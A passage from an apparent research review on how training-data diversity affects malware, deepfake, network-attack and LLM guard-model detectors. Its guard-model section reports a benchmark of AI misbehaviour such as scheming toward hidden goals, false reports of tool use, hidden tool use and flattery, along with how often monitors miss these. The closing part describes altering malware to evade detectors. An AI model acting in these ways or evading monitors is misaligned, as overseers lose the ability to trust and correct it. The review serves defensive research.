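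Simpler ways of choosing families didn't work. Training on the five families that had transferred best to others gave an average detection rate of about 70%, but the rate varied greatly between test families. Using the best 35 made little difference, and the average fluctuated between 71% and 81%. Training on the ten families that had transferred worst produced a detector that recognised those ten almost perfectly but missed nearly all others.

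A hard split is useful for comparing detectors, but it can't be used to estimate how much new malware a detector will catch. The search deliberately picks families that are hard for MalConv to connect, and real attackers don't choose their malware that way. The malware and the benign files also come from different collections, so a detector could still score better by recognising which collection a file came from, however carefully the search separates the families.

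## Experiments that vary diversity in image and speech deepfake detection

Leaving a group out of training shows how well a detector performs on unfamiliar attacks, but not whether more varied training data would have helped. To test that, researchers have to train the same model several times on the same number of items, changing only how many groups the items come from. This is hard with malware because few families have enough usable files, but deepfake researchers can make their own attacks. They can generate as many fakes as they need, they know the output is fake, and they can divide a fixed number of fakes among a few generators or thousands.

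The experiments mostly test ordinary generator output, which is easier to study than the fakes attackers use. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, point out that a malicious user typically wants a single fake image and can pick one that happens to get past the detector. The experiments therefore measure how well detectors handle new generators, but not how well they handle people who choose or edit what the generators produce.

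### From three generators to 3,333

For *Community Forensics*, Park and Owens (2024) collected 2.7 million images from 4,803 generators. They downloaded 4,763 of these from Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, and all of them appear to be latent diffusion models. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing it in steps, and a latent one does this on a compressed version of the picture. Many of the 4,763 are adaptations of a single model, Stable Diffusion. The researchers chose another 19 generators by hand to cover other designs, including generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator is trained to make images that a second network mistakes for real ones. They used the remaining 21, including 11 commercial generators, only for testing.

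In the main experiment, Park and Owens trained detectors on between 3 and 3,333 of the latent diffusion models. Each training set had 100,000 images, and they drew ten random selections of generators for each number tested. Detection improved steadily with the number of generators and began to level off beyond about 1,000. The largest gains were on GANs and on diffusion models that work directly on pixels, even though the training sets contained neither. Park and Owens suggest that each adaptation of Stable Diffusion adds variety, such as different subjects or a different way of resizing and compressing images.

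A set of 100,000 images from 3,333 generators contains only about 30 from each, so a detector can benefit from a generator even when few of its images are in the training set. The results for the smallest numbers of generators are harder to interpret. With three generators, each would have to supply tens of thousands of images, but the collection averages about 400 per generator, so the team presumably either made more for these runs or repeated some. If images were repeated, the training sets with fewer generators would also have fewer distinct images, and the experiment would overstate the benefit of diversity.

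A second experiment compared training on 1,000 random generators with training on the ten most popular ones, while varying the number of images. Detectors trained on the 1,000 generators did better at every size, and performance began to level off at about 27,000 images. The gap was noticeably wider in accuracy, which depends on the threshold, than in average precision, which depends only on how the detector ranks images. Park and Owens take this as a sign that variety helps place the threshold correctly. Popular generators may differ from random ones in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of generators.

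Their best detector, trained on the full training set, had a mean average precision of 0.987 on the 21 test generators but an accuracy of 89.2%, so it mislabelled about one image in nine. They warn that such error rates are still too high for many critical applications. They also don't intend the dataset for training detectors that go straight into use, because a mistake could mean falsely accusing an artist of faking an image or certifying misinformation as real.

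### Different types of generator

Park and Owens also trained detectors on images from the 4,763 latent diffusion models or the 19 hand-picked generators, and tested them on images from commercial generators. The two training sets gave similar results, although the first had 1.9 million images and the second had 774,000. Combining them worked better than using either alone. The combined set was larger, but in the other experiment extra images had stopped making much difference long before the set reached this size, so the mixture of generator types probably accounts for most of the gain.

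The number of generators in a dataset can therefore be a poor guide to its value for training. Park and Owens used their own training method on RED140, an earlier dataset with 140 generators, and the resulting detector had a mean average precision of 0.764 on their test set. A published detector trained on GenImage, which has eight generators, scored 0.912. GenImage has ten times as many images, which may have helped. But its generators also include Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which are closely related to some of the test generators, while most of RED140 comes from an older collection of GANs, autoencoders and similar designs. This fits the theoretical prediction that a new source helps most when it resembles the attacks a detector will be used against.

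Adding generators to the training data can make a detector worse at detecting images from other kinds of generator. In *Combating Pattern and Content Bias*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on features from CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions, using images from two GANs, then three, then four. As the number of GANs rose, the classifier got better at detecting GAN images but significantly worse at detecting diffusion images. The researchers think it came to rely on features peculiar to GANs.

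This seems to conflict with Park and Owens's finding that training on more diffusion models improved the detection of GAN images. But the two experiments differ in scale, and Zhang and colleagues added their GANs in one fixed order instead of drawing random sets, so which GANs they added may matter more than how many. The first two GANs create images from scratch, while the third and fourth, CycleGAN and GauGAN, turn one image into another, so adding these may have changed the subject matter of the training set. The safest reading is that adding a few more generators of one type can make a detector too specialised.

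Zhang and colleagues also trained their own detector, MAFL, on each possible pair of seven generators. It did clearly better when trained on two generators than on one. But MAFL includes a second network trained to tell the generators apart, and the detector learns to avoid features that make this possible. With only one generator there is nothing to tell apart, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much a second generator would help an ordinary detector.

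### Sources and generators of fake speech

A fake voice recording has a source, the collection of real speech that supplied the voice or text, and a generator, the program that produced the sound. In *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection*, Huang, Mao and Qian (2025) varied the two separately. In one set of experiments, they used one, two, four or eight sources, half of them English and half Chinese, with the same four generators throughout. In the other, they used between one and 16 generators with the same two sources. They ran each setting three times with different random combinations.

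The experiments also varied how much data each source or generator contributed, which allows comparisons with the same total amount of data. One full source gave 40,000 fake and 10,000 real recordings, and one eighth of each of eight sources gave the same totals. Training on the eight sources consistently gave better results. In the generator experiments, the best overall result came from using all 16 generators with only 2,500 fakes from each.

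Huang and colleagues measured performance in three ways:

- **Equal error rate (EER)** is the error at the threshold where the detector wrongly flags the same share of real recordings as it misses of fake ones. A lower EER means that the detector separates the two better.
- **Accuracy** is the share of recordings classified correctly at a fixed threshold of 0.5.
- **Calibrated detection error (CDE)** is the harmonic mean of the EER and the share classified wrongly. With an EER of 5% and an accuracy of 85%, it is 2 × 5 × 15 / (5 + 15) = 7.5%.

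More sources consistently lowered the EER but sometimes reduced accuracy. More generators strongly raised accuracy but had a less consistent effect on the EER. The researchers hypothesize that varied sources help a detector learn what real speech sounds like, and that varied generators make it more confident when it labels something fake. The generator result resembles the image experiment in which variety helped accuracy more than ranking.

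CDE fell as a power law with the number of sources and with the number of generators, which means that each doubling cuts the error by the same proportion. For example, if going from one generator to two reduced the error from 20% to 16%, going to four would reduce it to 12.8% and going to eight to about 10.2%. Each doubling would still help, but by fewer percentage points. The evidence for a power law is weak because the curves have only four points for sources and five for generators. They also come from the runs that used each source or generator in full, so 16 generators meant 16 times as much data as one. The comparisons that kept the total amount of data equal are therefore better evidence that diversity helps.

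The training sources also overlap with the test sets. Huang and colleagues trace four of the datasets behind their ten test sets to two collections of real speech, VCTK and AISHELL-3, which are both among the eight training sources. Adding training sources makes it more likely that training includes a collection used to build a test set, so some of the benefit of more sources may come from this overlap.

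### A balanced selection against everything available

Developers usually pool existing datasets instead of generating their own. Huang and colleagues pooled 12 datasets with about 6,400 hours of speech, three quarters of it from just two datasets. Adding datasets usually helped, and the average EER fell from 8.8% with two datasets to 3.3% with all 12. But going from six datasets to eight raised the error on one test set, ADD2023, from 12.6% to 16.2%. They attribute this to large datasets dominating the training.

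Their remedy is to treat each combination of source and generator as a group. They take up to a fixed number of fake recordings from each group, then add real recordings from the matching sources in proportion. An alternative keeps all the data but draws from small groups more often. The table gives EERs, with separate columns for the only two test sets from datasets outside the pool.

| Training data | Hours | Average of 10 test sets | InTheWild | ODSS |
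|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything pooled | 6,400 | 3.29% | 1.21% | 6.57% |
| At most 100 fakes per group | 40 | 3.43% | 1.63% | 4.88% |
| At most 500 | 200 | 2.77% | 1.34% | 3.85% |
| At most 2,500 | 800 | 2.69% | 1.24% | 3.90% |
| At most 12,500 | 2,900 | 2.72% | 1.23% | 4.39% |
| Everything, drawn more evenly | 6,400 | 2.34% | 1.16% | 3.44% |

Training on a balanced 200 hours, about 3% of the pool, gave better results on average than training on the whole pool. Every limit from 500 upwards also beat the whole pool, so the choice of limit doesn't explain the result. The last row shows that the extra recordings still helped somewhat when the team drew from them evenly.

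Nearly all of the average improvement from the 200-hour selection came from ODSS and ADD2023, and the selection did slightly worse than the full pool on four of the ten sets, including InTheWild. Huang and colleagues class two sets, ASVspoof2019 and DECRO, as familiar to the detector. They count the other eight as unseen, but six of those come from datasets whose training portions were in the pool. Those six may contain new generators, but the recording conditions and the real speech are probably familiar. On the two sets from outside the pool, the selection did much better than the full pool on one and marginally worse on the other.

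The team then trained a final detector on 12,000 evenly sampled hours and tested it on fake speech from nine commercial services. It flagged 96% of the recordings, while a larger model that other researchers had trained on 74,000 hours flagged 86%. On Qwen3, the hardest service, they flagged 87% and 40% respectively. Balance may not be the main reason for the gap, because the team had also added fakes from seven recent generators to its training data. The test contained no real recordings, so it gives no false-positive rate.

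### Good results from one or two generators

Some detectors have done well with very little diversity, at least for a while. In 2019, Wang and colleagues trained a detector only on images from a GAN called ProGAN and tested it on 11 generators, including ProGAN itself. They varied the number of object categories, such as cats or horses, in the training images. ProGAN needs a separately trained model for each category, so adding a category also added a generator of the same design. Frank and Holz (2021), in *[RE] CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, repeated the experiment with their own code. The table shows mean average precision.

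| Object categories | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.3% | 84.3% |
| 4 | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| 8 | 87.9% | 90.0% |
| 16 | 91.4% | 91.8% |
| 20 | 90.8% | 93.8% |

Each added category came with 36,000 more images, so volume rose along with variety. To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues also trained on 10% to 80% of the images while keeping all 20 categories. Performance fell much less than when they removed categories, which again suggests that variety matters more than volume.

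Wang and colleagues concluded that adding categories stops helping at around 16. Frank and Holz disagreed because their own score kept rising, but two test sets account for all of that last rise, and both gave unstable results when they repeated a run with identical settings. On one of the test sets, a set of face swaps, the score at 20 categories was 94% with Frank and Holz's version of the image alterations and 73% with a version that matched the original study. They concede that the levelling-off might be related to chance, but the continued rise in their own score might be too.

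Altering the training images mattered about as much as adding categories. With all 20 categories, Wang and colleagues' detector scored 84.4% when they randomly blurred images during training and 93.0% when they randomly compressed them. Using both blurring and compression raised average precision on one GAN from 67% to 98% but lowered it on the face swaps from 98% to 66%. The apparent benefit of a diverse dataset can therefore depend on how the team processed the images.

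The 2019 detector also worked on StyleGAN2, a newer GAN, with an average precision of 99%. Wang and colleagues inferred that a detector trained on current generators can work on future ones built from similar parts. The similarity turned out to matter, because the detector was only 51% accurate, about the same as guessing, when Park and Owens tested it on their newer collection of mostly diffusion and commercial models.

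A 2023 detector by Ojha and colleagues was also trained only on ProGAN images, but it used a simple classifier on CLIP's features. When Park and Owens tested it on Ojha and colleagues' own benchmark, which includes diffusion models, its mean average precision was 0.957, so good features had made up for the lack of diversity in its training data. On the newer collection, its mean average precision was 0.592 and its accuracy was 54%. Park and Owens found that fine-tuning the whole pretrained network, which Ojha and colleagues had left fixed, consistently improved detection.

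A better training method may further reduce the need for diversity. Zhang and colleagues trained MAFL on images from two diffusion models and reached a mean average precision of 96% across 15 generators, including those two. With only 320 training images, accuracy stayed above 80% on both diffusion models and GANs. The detectors from 2019 and 2023 also did well on the generators of their time, so MAFL's results are not yet evidence that training on two generators will be enough to detect images from later ones.

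### Thirty generators against fifteen new ones

*So-Fake* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the speech researchers, introduces a harder test for images on social media. Its training set has about two million images, with fakes from 30 generators. The out-of-distribution (OOD) test has 100,000 images, with fakes from 15 commercial generators absent from training and real pictures from five social networks. Detectors must classify each image as real, fully synthetic or tampered, meaning that a model has changed only part of a real picture. The score is the average accuracy over the three classes, so guessing would give about 33%.

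EFFORT, the best detector on familiar data, fell from 95.5% there to 65.5% on the out-of-distribution (OOD) test. The best existing detector on the OOD test scored 65.6%, and the team's own method scored 72.0%. Training on thirty generators was not enough for reliable results, though these scores don't show how much worse a detector trained on three would have done.

EFFORT did worst on tampered images in the OOD test, classifying only 28% of them correctly, compared with 95% of real images and 74% of fully synthetic ones. Although the training set used 30 generators in total, all its tampered images came from just three editing models. This lack of diversity may explain part of the failure, but the edits were also larger in the OOD test, where they typically covered 22% of the picture, compared with 7% in training. EFFORT may also have labelled some tampered images as fully synthetic, which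 would still have alerted a moderator to a fake.

The real images also came from different sources, and EFFORT misclassified 5.3% of those from social networks, compared with 0.8% of those from the public datasets. Adding real images from social networks to the training data would address this more directly than adding fakes from more generators, which would not necessarily correct it.

### Which kinds of diversity helped

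Across these experiments, including different types of generator was the most efficient way to add diversity. Adding generators of a single type also worked, but required far more of them.

| What researchers changed | Effect | Where gains faded |
|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion models, from 3 to 3,333 (Park and Owens) | Steady improvement, largest on other types | About 1,000 |
| Types of generator (Park and Owens) | 19 varied generators matched 4,763 similar ones | Not tested |
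| GANs, from two to four (Zhang and colleagues) | Better on GANs, worse on diffusion models | Immediately, for diffusion models |
| Object categories, from 2 to 16 (Wang and colleagues) | Average precision up by 10 points | About 16, though disputed |
| Balance between groups of fake speech (Huang and colleagues) | Average EER down by 16% with 3% of the data | About 2,500 fakes per group |

The case for diverse data requires better detection at the same false-positive rate, and not all of the gains meet that standard. Some of the improvement in accuracy came from a better-placed threshold, which an operator could get more easily by setting the threshold on real images or recordings from its own service. Improvements in average precision and EER are stronger evidence because they mean the detector separates real from fake better.

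Neither measure gives the detection rate at the low false-positive rates that operators need. At the 12-dataset pool's lowest average EER, 2.34%, a detector would wrongly flag about 23,000 of every million real recordings.

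## Experiments that vary diversity in malware, network and guard-model training

Experiments with malware and network attacks usually control diversity less tightly than the deepfake experiments, so their results are harder to attribute to diversity alone.

### Adding malware families

Dambra and colleagues used their balanced collection of 670 Windows malware families to test how the number of families affects detection. They built datasets with 70 to 670 families, using 50 to 80 files from each, and trained and tested random forests on them. The benign files came from software packages that the team installed on a clean Windows machine.

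The team also tested on 18,000 malicious files from 1,500 other families. These files came from the same stream of VirusTotal reports, but the team had left them out of the balanced collection because it had found fewer than 100 files from each family.

As the number of training families rose, accuracy on those families generally fell slightly, while accuracy on unseen families rose. A team that relied on a random split would therefore have chosen the narrower training set, even though it was worse for novel attacks.

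The researchers don't report keeping the total number of files constant in this test, so the models trained on more families probably also saw more files. Extra files alone may not have mattered much, though the evidence for this covers only known families. With all 670 families, raising the number of files per family from 50 to 80 changed the F1 of a detector that examined file contents from 0.960 to 0.958.

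In *Multifamily Malware Models*, Basole, Di Troia and Stamp (2022) had already measured how much worse detectors perform when they cover more families. They trained detectors on between one and 20 families, with 1,000 files from each. With many families, random forests and nearest-neighbour models, which classify a file by the labels of similar training files, performed far better than the other types of model. Each detector used only 20 features regardless of the number of families, which may have made the broad training sets harder to learn from. Basole and colleagues tested only on known families, so their results don't show whether the broader training helped with new ones.

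### Balanced and unbalanced training sets

Dambra and colleagues also compared two ways of sampling the 670 families. The balanced set contained 24 or 25 malicious files from each family, 16,611 in total. The unbalanced set had the same uneven family sizes as the MOTIF collection and contained 4,821 malicious files.

The table shows F1 on known families and the detection rate on both the 1,500 unseen families and a set of 16,500 malicious files. Antivirus products had given the files in that last set only generic names, so some may belong to known families.

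| Features | Training set | Known families (F1) | Unseen families | Malware without a family name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File contents | Balanced | 0.957 | 81.5% | 94.3% |
| File contents | Unbalanced | 0.961 | 65.3% | 81.0% |
| Behaviour | Balanced | 0.926 | 89.8% | 80.5% |
| Behaviour | Unbalanced | 0.921 | 85.5% | 32.8% |
| Both | Balanced | 0.948 | 90.8% | 98.5% |
| Both | Unbalanced | 0.940 | 63.7% | 75.8% |

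The two training sets gave almost the same results on known families, but the balanced set did better in every test on other malware, by 4 to 48 percentage points. The researchers think the unbalanced set had too few files from many families for the model to learn what those families looked like.

That may be right, but the balanced set also had 3.4 times as many malicious files. Malware also made up a larger share of it, because the team paired each set with the same 16,611 benign files. A model trained mostly on benign files tends to label more files benign, which alone would lower its score on test sets that contain only malware. These tests also can't measure the false-positive rate. To isolate the effect of balance, the team could have drawn about seven files from each family, to match the size of the unbalanced set, and compared the two models at the same false-positive rate.

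### Why behaviour carried over better than file contents

When the training set was balanced, the detector that used behaviour caught more malware from unseen families than the one that used file contents. The behavioural detector caught 89.2% of malware from known families and 89.8% from unseen ones, while the rate for the detector that used file contents fell from 95.7% to 81.5%. Dambra and colleagues say that both deteriorated significantly, but they compare accuracy on a mixture of benign and malicious files with accuracy on malware alone.

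By a standard measure of feature importance, about half of the file-content detector's decisions depended on short byte sequences. These work much like the signatures in traditional antivirus software, and a new malware family can easily lack them.

The behavioural detector relied more on behaviour that many malware families share. Changes to the Windows registry, a database of system settings, accounted for 25% of its feature importance, compared with only 0.6% in a model trained to identify the family instead. Malware from many families edits the same registry entries, for example to start automatically or to switch off security features. These edits are little help in identifying a file's family, but they help to separate malware, including malware from new families, from ordinary software.

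Behavioural features still needed diverse training data. With few training families, they performed worse than file contents on unseen malware, and they outperformed file contents only as the number of families grew. Many behavioural features are very specific, such as the name of a file that a program opens, so a model trained on a few families can easily learn details found only in those families.

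Recording behaviour also has practical drawbacks. The team ran each file for up to five minutes in an isolated machine, and many did too little there to fill in all the features. The behavioural detector caught 80.5% of malware without a family name, while the detector using file contents caught 94.3%. Using both types of feature gave the best result on both sets, provided the training data were balanced.

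### Collecting new traffic to remove a shortcut

A team that knows why a model fails in a new environment can look for the particular data the model lacks. Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *In Search of netUnicorn*, tested this approach with a platform that can run the same data-collection plan in different networks.

Their models had to detect brute-force attacks, in which a program tries many passwords on a web service. The training traffic came from devices on the campus of the University of California, Santa Barbara, and the test traffic came from machines at three cloud providers. The team trained four types of model and repeated these steps:

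1. Train the models on campus traffic and test them on cloud traffic.
2. Use a tool called Trustee to build a small decision tree that imitates each model, so that people can read which features it relies on.
3. Decide whether those features have a plausible connection with the attack. If they don't, work out how the data collection made them predictive.
4. Change the collection plan and record new campus traffic.
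5. Train the models again on the new traffic.

In the first round, all the models relied almost entirely on "time to live", a counter in each packet that every router lowers by one. Nearly all the devices producing benign traffic on campus had the same value because of how the network was laid out. In the cloud, the models classified benign connections with other values as attacks.

The team then used a wider mix of devices for both benign and malicious traffic. This removed the first shortcut, but the models began relying on the amount of data the server advertised it could accept at the start of a connection, which should be only weakly related to an attack. In the third round, the team changed the attack program to open a new connection for each password attempt, and increased the amount and variety of benign traffic. The decision trees then showed no obvious shortcut.

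| Round | Collection plan | F1 on campus | F1 in the cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | 1.00 | 0.56–0.66 |
| 2 | More varied devices | 0.97–1.00 | 0.61–0.78 |
| 3 | Changed attack program, more varied benign traffic | 0.88–0.97 | 0.92–0.95 |

This is direct evidence that acting on the results of an out-of-distribution (OOD) test can improve a model. Scores fell on the campus traffic but rose in the cloud, so a team that looked only at campus scores would have kept the first version. However, the attack was always password guessing, so the model improved at handling a new network more than a new attack.

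More data of the original kind didn't have the same effect. Doubling the data each round under the original plan gave F1 scores in the cloud of 0.51 to 0.57 at first and 0.67 to 0.82 after the next doubling. But the comparison didn't use equal amounts of data. In an extended version of the experiment, the campus data grew from about 6,600 connections in the first round to 150,000 in the third.

The extended version also added a second test environment, in which campus devices contacted servers in the cloud. F1 there rose from 0.32–0.59 to 0.93–0.94, so the improvement wasn't confined to one network. The final scores may still be slightly too high, because the team cited poor results in the cloud as one reason for judging that a feature was a shortcut and collecting more data.

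Deleting the suspect feature worked for some models. In the second round, it raised one neural network's score to 0.91, nearly as high as the new data did, but left the random forest's at 0.63. Beltiukov and colleagues also generated extra records by interpolating between existing ones. This improved the first two datasets only slightly and the third hardly at all, since it was already good.

The team then switched to a different password-guessing program. Average F1 fell to 0.84, mostly because the models missed more attacks, and rose to 0.93 after the team retrained them on traffic from both programs. The team didn't test the retrained models on a third program, which would have been new to them.

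Removing shortcuts this way can take several rounds and requires someone who understands the network. For example, Beltiukov and colleagues describe a public dataset in which models could detect Heartbleed, an attack that steals data from a server's memory, from large replies alone. Adding benign downloads with large replies removed that shortcut, but the models could then rely on unusually long connections, which existed only because of a bug in the attack program.

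### Generating extra training data

Collecting new attacks is slow, so some researchers train a generative model on the attacks they have and add its output to the training set. *Taming Data Challenges in ML-based Security Tasks Using Generative AI* tests six existing generators and a new one, Nimai, on seven tasks. The team generated enough synthetic examples to make all classes in each training set the same size.

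Nimai can vary a single example by converting it into a short code, blanking out part of the code, and filling the gaps with values it has learned to predict. It can also generate examples of a class from scratch.

The gains in the table are relative, so a 33% gain for route hijacking means the F-score rose from 0.605 to about 0.80. The table omits gains that the team considered unreliable because they varied too much between runs.

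| Task | Real training items | Best F-score gain from a generative model |
|---|---|---|
| Find networks that hijack internet routes | 180 | 33% |
| Detect hidden cryptocurrency mining on smart devices | 43,866 | 17% |
| Name the family of a malicious file | 434 | 14% |
| Name the class of a malicious file, over 12 months | 752 | 59% in the best month, none in four months |
| Detect malware traffic on the Tor anonymity network | 8,115 | 16% |
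| Classify website cookies by purpose | 21,046 | None |
| Identify operating systems from traffic | 8,271 | None |

The best gain for each task overstates what a developer could expect, because the developer would have to choose a generator in advance. On route hijacking, Nimai raised the F-score by 33%, but one generator that uses a language model lowered it by 72%. On Tor traffic, only one generator gave a reliable gain and most made detection worse. Five of the six existing generators also failed to produce usable data for at least one task, often because the data had too many features.

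The researchers found that generators perform poorly when benign and malicious examples overlap or have unreliable labels. To test this, they changed the labels of 20% of one class in the route-hijacking data. Generators that had improved detection then made it worse by as much as 37%. The cookie data already had this problem, since 3,707 training items had exactly the same features as an item with a different label.

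Balancing the classes may also explain part of the gains. The route-hijacking data had only 17 hijackers among 180 networks, and adding synthetic hijackers makes a model more likely to flag a network as a hijacker. This can raise the F-score even if the model is no better at separating hijackers from other networks. SMOTE, an older method that interpolates between existing examples, gave gains of 13% on route hijacking and 14% on cryptocurrency mining without any generative model. Its 2% gain on the cookie task was the only reliable one for that task.

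The largest gain, 59%, came from a test on later malware, but all of that malware belonged to classes in the training data. The study gives no separate result for unseen attack families. A generator trained on 17 hijackers can vary the patterns in those 17, but it has no information about techniques that none of them used.

Synthetic data may be more useful once a few new examples are available. The team took the two months in which the malware classifier did worst, labelled between nine and 64 uncertain files from earlier months, and used Nimai to create variations on them. In the worse of the two months, adding these variations gave an F-score of 0.54, compared with 0.33 when the team added only the labelled files and 0.43 when it generated data without them. These are the best results from several choices of month, and the method didn't improve performance in any of the other ten months.

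### Guard models and unfamiliar failures

Guard models have a similar problem when a language model fails in a way that their training data didn't cover. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) introduce a test called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. Commercial guard models have already been trained on many kinds of harmful conversation, so the researchers trained their own on 85,164 labelled conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure.

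Only one of the seven, jailbreaks, is an attack by a user. In the others, the language model itself produces the harmful output, for example by flattering the user excessively, writing insecure code or reporting that a failed action succeeded. The results are so only indirect evidence about hostile prompts, but the test design applies to both hostile prompts and harmful outputs.

The researchers set each guard model's threshold so that it flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. The main guard model, built on the language model Gemma 2 9B, detected 90.8% of familiar failures but an average of only 31.3% across the seven unseen kinds. The paper reports an average of 38.8%, which includes the familiar failures.

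Feng and colleagues tested whether more diverse training would help by adding some of the seven kinds to the training data. A simple before-and-after comparison could be misleading because some kinds are closely related. For example, two involve deception about the use of software tools, and training on one improved detection of the other.

The researchers therefore compared two ways of using the same extra data. Suppose that excessive flattery is the kind they leave out:

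- **Union:** They train six guard models, each on the original data plus one of the other six kinds. A conversation counts as detected if any of the six models flags it.
- **All-but-one:** They train a single guard model on the original data plus all six other kinds.

Both approaches can benefit if one of the six kinds resembles flattery. Only the all-but-one model can learn something from the six kinds together that it couldn't learn from any one of them. If it detects more flattery than the union does, the difference should come from the diversity of the training data.

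| Kind of failure left out | Original guard model | Union | All-but-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46% | 69% | 61% |
| False reports about tool use | 1% | 28% | 31% |
| Hidden tool use | 3% | 24% | 41% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Scheming | 37% | 58% | 82% |
| Excessive flattery | 50% | 59% | 58% |
| Controlling advice | 83% | 91% | 89% |
| Average | 31% | 47% | 52% |

Combining the data helped considerably with hidden tool use and with scheming, where the language model's written reasoning reveals a concealed harmful goal. It made little difference for most other kinds, and for jailbreaks the union was better. The researchers repeated the experiment with five other language models as the base, and scheming was the only kind for which the all-but-one model beat the union every time. They conclude that diversity helps with some kinds of failure but not reliably.

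The comparison may be slightly unfair to the all-but-one model. Each of the six models in the union can wrongly flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, so together they could flag up to 6%, while the all-but-one model flags 1%. At the same false-positive rate, the union would probably detect less.

The additional data helped on average, which may matter more to a developer than whether the combination adds something extra. The all-but-one models detected between 11 and 20 percentage points more of the unseen failures than the original guard models, depending on the underlying language model. The extra data increased the number of training conversations by no more than about 11%, so volume is unlikely to explain the gain.

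But part of the gain may come from a shortcut. All the added conversations were examples of failures, so a model could learn that any conversation involving tools is suspicious. The researchers set the threshold on ordinary safe conversations, so it wouldn't reveal this. Akhi's prompt detector made a similar mistake when it learned to treat all encoded text as an attack.

### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

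A guard model can work alongside a second detector that measures how unusual a conversation is, not whether it is harmful. Feng and colleagues tested several such detectors, and two worked best.

The first uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. The researchers trained the model on safe conversations, so text unlike them tends to have high perplexity. Because the score is an average over the whole conversation, a few suspicious words in a long exchange may barely change it.

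The second uses the Mahalanobis distance. The researchers recorded the guard model's internal activity on safe training conversations and calculated its average, μ, and its covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how the values vary together. For a new conversation with activity x,

distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

With only one value, the distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. If the value averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a conversation that produces 16 has a distance of 3. If the standard deviation is 6, the distance is 1.

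The researchers added a weighted unfamiliarity score to the guard model's own score, choosing the largest weight that didn't reduce detection of familiar failures. With both detectors, average detection of the seven unseen kinds of failure rose from 31% to 39%. Much of the gain came from jailbreaks, where detection rose from 46% to 70%, while detection of insecure code stayed below 1%. A guard model with 1.5 billion parameters and both detectors did slightly better than a 32-billion-parameter model without them.

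Adding a detector also causes more false alarms on harmless inputs that the training data didn't cover. The researchers translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but it flagged 98% with the Mahalanobis detector added and 11% with the perplexity detector added instead. The false-positive rate on familiar conversations was 1% in each case, so testing only on those would have missed the problem.

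This is the difficulty that Sommer and Paxson described for intrusion detection, where harmless activity also keeps changing. It is easier to fix once someone knows what the harmless change is. Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's data reduced false alarms on Swahili from 98% to 8%, with no loss in average detection. However, a busy service may encounter many kinds of unfamiliar but harmless input, and somebody has to review examples of each.

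A malware classifier's uncertainty can also help indicate that a file belongs to an unfamiliar family. Dambra and colleagues trained a model to classify files into the 670 families and measured how widely it spread its probabilities among them, from 0 when one family received all the probability to 1 when every family received an equal share. This uncertainty was significantly higher for families absent from the training data. It could help analysts choose which files to examine, but the result doesn't include a false-alarm rate, and the outlier detectors tested on MOTIF did poorly at identifying new families.

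### Why some results are more consistent than others

Adding malware families steadily improved detection of unseen families, but adding kinds of failure to guard-model training had mixed results. One likely reason is that the guard-model experiment added only six kinds, while the malware experiment went up to 670 families. In the deepfake experiments, the gains from adding similar image generators began to level off only at around 1,000 generators. If a model learns only a little about failures in general from each kind, six may be too few for a consistent effect.

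The new groups also differed in how closely they resembled the old ones. The unseen malware families came from the same source and period as the training families, and all the files were the same type of Windows program. In MOOD, the researchers deliberately chose failures unlike the training data. Learning to recognise flattery probably teaches a guard model very little about insecure code, which may explain why detection of insecure code stayed so low, as the theory predicts.

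Features also matter, because a detector can use what different groups have in common only if its input features record it. Registry changes connected new malware families with old ones, but byte sequences often didn't. The password-guessing models had useful features from the start, but relied on shortcuts until the team changed the data. Diversifying the data generally might eventually have removed those shortcuts, but the team learned what to vary by inspecting the models. Fomin's standard remedies, by contrast, reweighted or altered existing prompt data without collecting more, and they did little to improve detection on held-out datasets.

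The studies appear to disagree partly because they measured success differently. Dambra and colleagues report the whole improvement from adding families, including any benefit from extra files or from similarities between particular families. Feng and colleagues focus on the improvement that remains after accounting for such similarities. The guard models also improved on average when measured by a simple before-and-after change. Their thresholds were set to the same false-positive rate on familiar conversations, but the malware tests on unseen families contained no benign files, so some of the improvement there could come from a greater tendency to flag any file as malicious.

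## Altered attacks as a substitute for new ones

New attacks are scarce by definition, so researchers often make substitutes by altering known ones, as in a perturbation test. Zaro cites several studies that train or test detectors on synthetic variants of known attacks and present these variants as "zero-day" (previously unseen) attacks. A detector that withstands such changes should catch more disguised copies of old attacks, but researchers have rarely tested whether it also catches more new attack families.

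### How a perturbation test works

The tester first decides which parts of an attack the attacker could change, and by how much. For example, an intruder controls what their own computer sends and when, but not how the victim's computer replies. The tester then searches within those limits for the version of each attack that the model rates least suspicious, and counts how many of these versions still trigger an alarm.

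One of Zaro's neural networks still caught 97% of attacks after large random changes to them, but only 19% when a search program chose changes of the same size by repeatedly querying the model.

The altered attack also has to remain an attack. Many models receive a list of numbers describing a file or connection, and changing the numbers is much easier than producing a working program that has them. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call changes to the numbers feature-space attacks and changes to the real object problem-space attacks. They list four things to specify when designing a problem-space attack:

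- **Available changes:** what the attacker can add, remove or edit.
- **Preserved behaviour:** what the altered object must still do, and which tests confirm it.
- **Plausibility:** whether the object would look normal to a person inspecting it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing:** whether a simple cleaning step, such as deleting unused code, would undo the change.

Editing a real program usually changes several features at once, so some combinations of feature values that would fool a model may not correspond to any working program. A program can also change a great deal and still do the same thing, so a test that allows only small changes to feature values may exclude realistic attacks. Pierazzi and colleagues built a system that automatically altered real Android malware. The altered apps evaded both the Drebin detector and a hardened version of it, and each took a few minutes on average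 to produce.

### Altered attacks and unseen families compared

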